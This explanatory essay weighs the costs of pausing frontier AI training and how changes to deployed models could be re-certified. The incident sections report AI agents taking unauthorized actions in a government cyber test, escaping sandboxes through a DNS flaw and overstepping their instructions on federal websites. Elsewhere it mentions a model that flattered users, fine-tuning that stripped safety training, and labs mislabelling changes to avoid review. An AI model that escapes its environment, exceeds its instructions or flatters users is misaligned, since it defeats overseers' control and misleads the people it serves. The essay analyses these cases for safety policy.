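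Adding the full hardware loss to the full revenue loss would overstate the cost of a delay. A laboratory that rents extra chips to make up the lost time pays roughly the hardware figure and launches on schedule. If it doesn't make up the time, it loses revenue but doesn't pay for extra chips.

### Revenue, position and users

During a six-week delay, customers keep paying for the old model, so the laboratory loses only the extra revenue the new one would have earned. If the next model still arrives on its original date, the delayed model sells for six fewer weeks. If every later model is also delayed, the laboratory stays six weeks behind its plan.

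Lost competitive position is harder to price. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. The dollar value of a week's lead depends on how readily customers switch and whether they come back.

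Users also lose from a delay, because people generally buy a product only if it is worth more to them than its price. The laboratory's accounts don't show this loss. If users value the new model at twice what they pay, they lose another $5 million a day. Some losses are permanent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But a six-week delay to one model would delay a cure by six weeks only if the model were the bottleneck, and medical research has many other slow steps.

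### The pauses of 2026

After its two-week summer pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and test the safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It had reported two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. About 150 product engineers had been moving to security work since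 April.

In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, which would mean it stopped on September 20. The experimental models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach outside services. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The company may have stopped training several days before saying so. It had tightened security and barred frontier training from the internet by the time it resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

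OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorized behavior.

Anthropic's autumn delays were different because no incident prompted the main one. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a release delay, but Amodei's text is about pretraining. Customers lose nothing during those six weeks, and will lose something later only if the company doesn't make up the time. Anthropic separately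 paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result, and that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

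The companies have described these costs only in words. OpenAI mentioned "delays to frontier research", and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". If each pause had idled 100,000 chips, the hardware loss would have been about $34 million for OpenAI's two-week pause, $26 million for its 11-day pause and $101 million for Anthropic's six-week pause. The last figure is about 0.1% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale on November 19 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At $400,000 a year each, 100 reassigned specialists would add less than $5 million over six weeks. A company that calls such a delay very costly is probably thinking of its competitive position.

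### The argument against waiting alone

The usual argument is that no company should wait alone, because its rivals will not wait and it will lose its market position.

Delay plausibly weakens a laboratory's market position. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek. But the delay from checking has to be compared with the delays that follow a failure. Twice in three months, OpenAI had to stop training at short notice because its models had done things nobody had authorized. If earlier checks had prevented either incident, they could have saved time as well as avoided harm.

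Whether rivals will wait is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other in the summer, though each was responding to its own incidents. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff in September about a joint voluntary pause. But the day before Anthropic announced its six-week delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

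A company's example may also change what its rivals do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Amodei believes this influence is strongest for the leading company. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that leading also makes others race, and that a company can set an example from second place. If Mowshowitz is right, a company that falls slightly behind loses little of its influence.

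Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows for a company that cares about safety as well as profit only if the world would be in more danger should a careful company fall behind. Anthropic cited this danger in February 2026, when it removed a pledge to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. In the revised policy, Anthropic warned that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to add protections while others continued without them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

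A commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, put illustrative numbers on the premise. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company leads and 60% if a rival does. Stopping for good hands the lead to the rival and lowers the chance to 60%. A short pause is a different bet. If it raised the careful company's own chance to 85%, and had a probability s of costing it the lead, the overall chance would be:

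(1 − s)·85% + s·60%

This is better than 80% as long as s is below 20%. A company can therefore refuse to stop alone and still accept a six-week delay without contradicting itself, if the delay is unlikely to lose it the lead and it uses the time well.

Anthropic's conduct fits this calculation better than it fits the flat rule. Nine months after removing the pledge, it chose to delay pretraining. It still opposes stopping altogether, and it kept the right to decide how long to wait. The case is an imperfect test, however. Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay barely slowed its work. OpenAI's slowdowns that autumn also reduced the risk that Anthropic would fall behind.

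### What a common rule changes

Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to wait before a release. Waiting costs a laboratory $100 million but makes a disaster less likely. A disaster at either laboratory would bring lawsuits and harsh restrictions on the whole industry, so each laboratory that waits reduces expected losses by $150 million for itself and by the same amount for the other. If only one waits, it loses $200 million of business to the other.

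| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | Each gains $200 million | Laboratory loses $150 million; rival gains $350 million |
| Laboratory releases | Laboratory gains $350 million; rival loses $150 million | Neither gains or loses |

Each laboratory is $150 million better off releasing, whatever its rival does, so both release and gain nothing. If a rule makes both wait, neither loses business to the other and each gains $200 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the comparison to the industry.

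A rule that makes laboratories wait equally keeps them from falling behind one another, but their chips still lose value. Users may also be worse off than if one company had waited alone, because no rival offers them a better model in the meantime. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, while also proposing shared safety standards. The rule also doesn't bind companies in other countries, so if every American laboratory waited six weeks, their lead over Chinese developers would shrink.

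Companies can't easily write such a rule themselves, since agreements between competitors to hold back products may break competition law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four arrangements, in increasing order of compulsion:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
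- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

In the third arrangement, a company that hides a bad result prevents delays for its rivals as well as itself, so the auditor needs to be independent of all the companies.

A company that publicly supports regulation may still oppose a particular rule. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can't rely on a rival's delay if it can't predict or verify it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down.

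### Fixed minimum waits

The simplest rule to verify is a minimum number of days. Anthropic has begun a small trial of such a rule. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from improving their successors too quickly for people to follow. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, recommended 60 to 90 days and may lengthen the company's own wait over time, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

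The length of the wait matters most if development becomes very fast. If each model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. If a laboratory produced a new model every three months, a 14-day wait would use up less than a sixth of the time each model had to help build its successor.

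This kind of wait leaves no chips idle, because researchers keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose 2.8 days' worth of work at the old speed by waiting 14 days for it. If it would double their speed, they lose 14 days' worth. The company therefore loses the most work, and is most tempted to make an exception, when self-improvement is fastest. The company also decides which models advance the frontier.

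In November 2026 Anna Wang proposed a wait of X days, starting when a laboratory files a checkpoint's fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same weights always give the same code, and in practice any change gives a different one, so an inspector could later confirm that the released weights match the filed fingerprint. Filing costs almost nothing and reveals nothing useful about the weights.

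Because filing costs little, the rule is also easy to exploit. A laboratory could file hundreds of checkpoints during training and choose one whose wait had run out before anyone tested it. The rule gives an honest laboratory a reason to skip small repairs. If testers find a defect on day 10 and engineers correct it by retraining, the new weights have a new fingerprint and the wait starts again. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't record the prompt, tools or classifiers used with them.

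### Whether days measure evidence

A fingerprint and a date can prove that a checkpoint has existed for 14 days, but not that anyone has examined it. In the model of checking a single change, time reduces risk only while testers are searching. If they need 10 days on average to find a serious defect, 14 days of work leaves a 25% chance of missing it. If they need 60 days on average, the chance is 79%, and if nobody searches, it is 100%.

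Requirements for evidence avoid this problem because a laboratory with faster tests could meet them sooner, whereas it gains nothing by finishing early under a fixed wait. OpenAI proposed in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. CyberScoop reports that Amodei would rather have rules that block training or deployment until safeguards catch up than limits on computing power for research, because such rules reward companies for building safer technology. But somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and a company losing $5 million a day has a reason to judge it leniently.

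A minimum wait can't be shortened by this kind of argument. It also guarantees time for work that more computing power can't speed up much, such as letting outside evaluators learn an unfamiliar system. The two rules can be combined, so that a laboratory proceeds only when the minimum wait is over and the evidence is sufficient. Anthropic's six-week delay has roughly this form, since the company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

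Planted defects help to estimate how fast testers work, and they could also show how much evidence a wait provides. Suppose testers find 12 of 20 planted defects in 14 days. At that rate, they need about 15 days on average to find a given defect and about 46 days to find 95% of them. If they find none of the 20, the 14 days provided almost no evidence about defects of that kind.

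## Which changes need a new certificate

If a minimum wait restarts with every new set of weights, it is as long for a small repair as for a complete retraining. To treat them differently, a laboratory has to decide how much of its old evidence still applies. Engineers call this change-impact analysis. For each piece of evidence behind the certificate, they work out which parts of the system it depends on and whether the change affects any of them. They keep the evidence that depends only on unaffected parts and collect the rest again.

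Reusing old results saves money but may let a defect through. In the earlier example, each day of checking cost $6 million and a serious defect would cost $2 billion. Saving five days, or $30 million, is worthwhile if it raises the chance of releasing a serious defect by less than 1.5 percentage points. If the defect would cost $20 billion, the limit is 0.15 percentage points.

Engineers can often trace these dependencies in conventional software, so many proofs remain valid after an edit. Retraining can alter any behavior of a model, so strictly speaking, no evidence about the old weights carries over to the new ones. In practice, laboratories argue that the new model resembles the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden goals that affect everything they do. It bases this on the company's experience with earlier models,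 experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training processes used for the current models, and tests of those models. The report also acknowledges that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and experience with earlier models would be most misleading in that case.

### Three triggers and how each one fails

No laboratory has the resources to fully analyze every edit, so most rules use a simpler trigger: the size of the change, a measured change in what the system can do, or a new use.

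The size of a change is easy to measure before testing, but a small change can have large effects. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. xAI traced the episode to a few lines of instructions, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The lines were active for about 16 hours, and the underlying model hadn't changed. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

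A measured change in capability is a more direct sign of danger. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It then extended its monitoring requirement from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. A company can act before it is certain, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. But a model can become more harmful without becoming more capable. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would have passed any test of dangerous capabilities, because its fault was in how it behaved toward people.

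A rule that requires a new certificate when a model's use changes would cover an unchanged model that a developer connects to a bank's payment system. The rule fails when users change the use themselves, because no engineer has made a change that could trigger a review. After the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI said that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

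A laboratory is therefore safer if any one trigger is enough to start a review. It also needs a short set of automatic tests that runs after every change, however small, because none of the three triggers would reliably have flagged Grok's new instructions in advance.

### How aviation handles changes

Developers of airliner software follow a standard called DO-178C. When they modify a program that a regulator has already accepted, they must determine which areas the change affects and verify those areas again. To find the affected areas, they can trace how data and control pass through the program, how its timing changes, and which requirements each part serves. They also have to analyze the effects of a new compiler or processor, even if nobody has edited the program. If they want to use the program where a failure would be more dangerous, they must supply the extra evidence required for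 that use.

Under American rules for whole aircraft, a change is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. The manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate (the approval of an aircraft's design) if a change is so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again.

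An AI laboratory could use the DO-178C method for changes to its serving software. For a retrained model, it could use only the method's practice of classifying changes by their effect, and it would have to measure that effect by testing, because nobody can trace it through the weights.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes to an AI medical device along with the device itself. The manufacturer describes the changes in a predetermined change control plan and, once the plan is approved, can make them without a separate authorization for each significant one, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and an updated version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

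A plan has three parts, summarized by Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

- A description of the planned modifications. The FDA wants them to be few, and specific enough for the manufacturer to test.
- The method for developing, validating and implementing them. This covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
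- An assessment of their impact. The manufacturer compares the modified device with the original, and considers how the modifications affect one another and what they do together.

A plan for software that looks for tumors in lung scans might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the software still finds a stated share of tumors in a test set. It wouldn't allow the software to start diagnosing a different disease. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains, with a flowchart, how to decide when a modification still needs a new submission.

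A plan mainly saves the manufacturer time. Without one, each significant update would have to wait for an FDA decision, which the agency aims to make within 90 days of its own review time. The manufacturer would also pay a fee for each application. The standard fee for a 510(k), the most common kind, was about $24,000 in fiscal 2025, so ten updates would cost about $240,000. With a plan, the manufacturer still has to write it, get it approved, and run every test in it.

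The method suits medical devices because they have a narrow purpose and testers can usually establish the right answer. Nobody could write such a plan for every way retraining might change a general assistant, but a plan for a safeguard with a single purpose is more realistic.

### The legal triggers

In the European Union, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become a provider with legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb for the underlying test of whether the modification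 significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

The 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training would have used a negligible fraction of the computing power used to train the model. The test is for determining who has to produce documents for the regulator, so missing such an attack isn't necessarily a fault. But a company that uses the test to decide whether old safety evidence still applies will be badly misled.

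The compute test doesn't apply to the laboratory that made the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any later training by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so no amount of retraining creates a new model. The provider must still keep its risk assessment up to date. At the six-monthly review under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI can leave a model's report unchanged if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. A laboratory that always has a better model due within a month could keep skipping updates, although each new model would need its own report.

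California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law sets no numerical test for a substantial modification, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI's framework describes its triggers for new testing in words, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. This gives the company room for judgment but makes it hard for an outsider to show that it failed to publish a required report.

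### The companies' own triggers

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it would revise it. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability, if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, major new features that make an old report inapplicable, and small updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Nobody can detect such an increase without testing the update, so the rule works only if OpenAI also tests updates it expects to be harmless.

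The framework ordinarily requires no further safety measures for models that OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distills (trains to imitate a larger model) from one that fell short of its "High" threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in capability. This exception is reasonable because if the original couldn't give dangerous help, it matters less whether a later version refuses to. It doesn't cover models derived from Astra, which OpenAI has placed at the higher "Critical" level. Their certificates depend on safeguards, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without changing what it can do.

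OpenAI also reuses evidence about safeguards. It expects most deployments to need few safeguards and little stress-testing beyond what earlier deployments already have. This saves a lot of work if a classifier built for one model still works with the next.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with more efficient training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, has no such numerical trigger. A public model now needs a separate analysis if it is significantly more capable than those already analyzed. For models in internal use, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model could pose significantly greater risks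 from misalignment or automated research than any it has analyzed.

### How small losses add up

Suppose an assistant passes 95% of a safety test, and a laboratory doesn't review updates that lower the score by one percentage point or less. Twenty such updates could lower the score to 75% without a single review. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the score by a point, the total change would typically be about 4.5 points. But updates that all aim to make a model more obliging could easily move the score in the same direction each time.

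The remedy is to compare each version with the last fully tested one instead of the previous one. If the laboratory allows a total fall of three points, the fall to 91% at the fourth update triggers a full review. The table shows the worst case, in which every update lowers the score by a point and reviewers accept every version the rules allow.

| Rule | Full reviews in 20 updates | Final score |
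|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous version; allow 1 point | 0 | 75% |
| Compare with the last fully tested version; allow 3 points | 5 | 75% |
| The same, and reject anything below 90% | 1 | 90% |

A fixed point of comparison ensures that somebody reviews the accumulated loss, but the reviewer can still accept it. Each accepted version becomes the new point of comparison, so the score can fall by 20 points in five reviewed steps. The laboratory therefore also needs a minimum score.

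Comparing with an older version also makes the loss easier to detect. The formula for comparing two groups in a human-uplift trial gives about 8,300 test items per version to detect a fall from 95% to 94%, and about 650 to detect a fall from 95% to 91%. A laboratory that uses a 1,000-item test and compares each version only with the previous one would usually mistake a real loss for noise in each of 20 successive comparisons.

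When a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one, the FDA's rules require it to use the authorized version of the existing device for the comparison, not a version that has since changed under a plan.

Anthropic's earlier trigger also counted accumulated change, since three 60% increases multiply to slightly more than a fourfold increase. The current rule compares a new model with all the models the company has analyzed, which should also catch a series of small steps. But a system card, the document a company publishes about a model at its release, can count as a public analysis. If every slightly better model gets a brief analysis in its own system card, each model becomes the baseline for the next, and the series may never trigger more than these brief analyses. The Risk Reports limit this problem because they cover every public model at least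 every six months. Anthropic may analyze similar models together in these reports but must justify the grouping.

### The checkpoint and the classifier

The laboratory with two changes waiting can go through its old certificate one piece of evidence at a time.

| Evidence | New classifier with old checkpoint | New classifier with new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that every answer gets a score | Keep, if the score has the same format | Keep, on the same condition |
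| Tests of what the checkpoint can do without safeguards | Keep | Repeat |
| Attacks on the classifier | Repeat | Repeat with the new checkpoint's answers |
| Rate of false alarms on harmless requests | Repeat | Repeat on a sample |
| Behavior in long programming sessions | Keep, but look for wrongly blocked answers | Repeat |
| How well people do a task without the model | Keep | Keep, if the task and the ordinary resources are the same |

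This suggests that the laboratory should first certify the new classifier with the old checkpoint, because that takes the least new work and closes a known jailbreak. It can then test the new checkpoint behind the new classifier, and never needs to test it behind the old one. This order also makes a rollback safer. If the new checkpoint causes problems after release, the laboratory can return to the old checkpoint behind the new classifier, a combination it has already certified.

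The official triggers are less definite. In Europe the retrained checkpoint isn't a new model, but its better programming might be a material change that requires an updated report. In California the answer depends on the laboratory's own definition of a substantial modification. OpenAI's framework would probably call for its automated tests, since a model that is better at long programming tasks may also be better at cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy would require a separate analysis only if the checkpoint were significantly more capable than the models already analyzed.

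Most of these rules are about models, so the classifier gets less attention. OpenAI's framework would cover replacing the classifier if the replacement made the existing safeguards report inapplicable. Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report or reporting noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Reporting afterward is sensible for an urgent repair, but it would also let a weaker classifier run for months before outsiders learned of it.

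The laboratory could write an FDA-style plan for future classifiers. The plan might allow retraining on newly discovered jailbreaks, as long as the new classifier still blocks every recorded attack that the old one blocked and stops no more than one harmless request in 10,000. It would also require a way to restore the old version within minutes. Each update would then need only the tests listed in the plan. Covering a new subject or exempting a group of users from blocking would require a full review.

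### Splitting and relabeling

If some changes get a lighter check, developers have an incentive to make their changes look minor. Under the European compute test, suppose a company modified a model four times, using 10% of the original computing power each time. It would stay below the one-third threshold if regulators counted each modification separately, but would use 40% in total. A laboratory can similarly split a risky retraining into several "routine" updates, or describe a new ability as an improvement to an old one.

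The clearest example is the Boeing 737 MAX. A US House committee's 2020 report quotes 2013 meeting notes about MCAS, software that could push the airplane's nose down automatically. Boeing employees worried that presenting it as a new function might make certification and pilot training more demanding, so they recommended describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had also agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per airplane if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing later let MCAS move the horizontal tail about four times as far as the original design allowed. MCAS played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. American aviation had detailed rules for classifying changes, but they depended heavily on the manufacturer's description of each change.

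An AI laboratory has similar incentives. If a full check takes five days and a light one takes a day, then at $6 million a day, labelling a change "minor" saves $24 million. If auditors fully checked one in ten "minor" changes at random, a manager who cared only about money would still mislabel a change unless being caught cost more than $240 million, or 48 days of the new checkpoint's revenue. If they checked half, the penalty would need to exceed $48 million. Occasional audits are therefore a weak deterrent unless the penalties are severe.

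Taking the classification away from the people who want the change released is more effective. OpenAI partly does this by having its Safety Advisory Group decide unclear cases, but somebody must first notice that a case is unclear and refer it. Software could help by comparing each version with the last fully tested one, listing every difference in weights, prompts, tools and safeguards, and running the same short tests however the change's author classified it. Splitting a change into smaller ones would then achieve little, because the differences from the tested version would add up.

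Abolishing the tiers would make faults harder to trace. If every change needed the same $30 million check, a laboratory with five changes would combine them and pay once. If the combined release went wrong, engineers might have to consider 31 possible explanations, because any one of the changes or any combination of them could be at fault. OpenAI's GPT-4o update also combined several changes.

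## When checking can keep pace with a stream of changes

Checking keeps pace with a stream of changes if it meets two conditions. The first concerns throughput, the number of changes a laboratory can check per month. Suppose λ (lambda) changes arrive each week, each check takes s weeks, and k teams work in parallel on different changes. Every week then brings λs team-weeks of work, and the teams can do k, so the laboratory needs:

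λs/k < 1

If the ratio stays above 1, the backlog grows without limit. The second condition concerns latency, the time it takes to check one change. Each check must finish before its result is out of date. A result goes out of date when another version replaces the tested version, or when people's use of the tested version has changed too much.

### Why a nearly full queue is slow

A team that can keep up with changes on average can still take months to clear one. In the simplest queue, changes arrive at random and the length of a check varies widely around its average. With one team, a change takes an average of s/(1 − λs) weeks to clear, including the wait, where s is the average length of a check in weeks and λ is the average number of changes arriving per week. The table uses an s of two weeks.

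| Average gap between changes | One team's load | Time to clear, one team | Time to clear, two teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 4 weeks | 2.1 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 67% | 6 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 2.2 weeks | 91% | 22 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 1.1 weeks | 182% | Backlog grows | 11.5 weeks |

Changes wait because they arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time to check. If every check took exactly two weeks, the 6 weeks to clear a change would fall to 4, and the 22 weeks to 12. If changes also arrived on a fixed schedule, none would wait and each would clear in two weeks. A laboratory can therefore shorten its queue without hiring anyone by spacing its changes evenly.

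A second team cuts the time from 22 weeks to 2.5, but adding more teams to work on separate changes can't bring it below the two weeks that each check takes. Putting more people or computers on the same check shortens only the parts that can be divided among them. If a check consists of a week of test runs and a week-long experiment that can't be sped up, ten times as much computing power reduces the two weeks to 1.1.

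### How often laboratories release models

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest retirement date exactly one year after release for most of the company's 2026 models. The implied release dates match those on endoflife.date, which tracks software lifetimes. Anthropic released models on six dates in 2025, about 55 days apart on average, and on 12 dates in 2026 up to November 9, about 25 days apart. These counts exclude the restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

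Much of the increase comes from a wider range of products. Within the Opus line, the average gap shrank less, from 93 days in 2025 to 60 days since then. The more capable Fable line has had gaps of 84 and 69 days. At OpenAI, numbered general-purpose models came about 70 days apart between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, by the dates on endoflife.date. From then until GPT-6.2 in November, the gaps ranged from 26 to 77 days and averaged 51. (GPT-5.3 came out only in chat and coding versions, so these averages skip it.)

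Companies also change their AI systems without releasing a new numbered model. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that between early May and early August 2026, the company released four versions of "chat-latest", a name developers can use to reach the latest model in ChatGPT. In February it changed its serving software to make two models run about 40% faster with the same weights, and in March it fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images.

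Old models also stay in service. In late November, Anthropic listed 16 active models, counting Fable and Mythos separately. The number in service is roughly the release rate multiplied by how long each model stays in service, so releasing twice as often doubles it unless the laboratory retires old models sooner. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, the laboratory has to test every model in service. Long lifetimes help checking in one way, because a result that arrives after the next release can still protect people using the older model.

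Outside evaluators would struggle to cover every release. Under the earlier generous assumption of 300 specialists in teams of six, each of ten laboratories would have five teams. If every model needed a four-month assessment and a new one arrived every 25 days, the load would be 0.96. That meets the throughput condition, but in the simple queue a model would wait an average of more than a year for a team. If only the Fable line needed the full assessment, the load would be about 0.3, and models would rarely wait. Lighter checks for smaller changes would therefore also shorten the wait for models that need the full assessment.

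### Code and capability grow at different rates

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier, according to Quartz. Anthropic uses a different baseline, saying that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, Fortune reported. Code volume probably overstates the growth in useful work. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it.

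The steepest acceleration is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

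Checking does not necessarily have to become seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, which would make the slow early line as unusual as the steep later one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small, and that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which this measure does not capture.

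Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. METR hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use several output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

METR's November report on Anthropic gives a more direct estimate. It found that the capabilities of the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributes most of the current speedup to AI doing AI research, but the public version of its report doesn't include its reasons. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's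 Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later.

Whatever the cause, the faster pace means that evidence about what a model can't do goes out of date sooner. At twice the old speed, six months' worth of progress takes three months. Within METR's range, it takes between two and about four and a half months. People who evaluate whole models therefore face roughly twice as many releases, with capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast, while people who review code face something closer to the eightfold increase.

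### The argument that checking must fall behind

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the most general form of the argument, comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

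The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples here apply them to an AI laboratory.

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": a short program with a clear test | "Runaway Risk Zone": weeks of agent work whose faults appear months later |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": a delicate laboratory procedure with a measurable result | "Pure Tacit Zone": a judgment about which risks society would accept |

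In most early commercial uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, a person could judge the result in seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies from these uses into the runaway zone, because a company that deploys unchecked work keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk.

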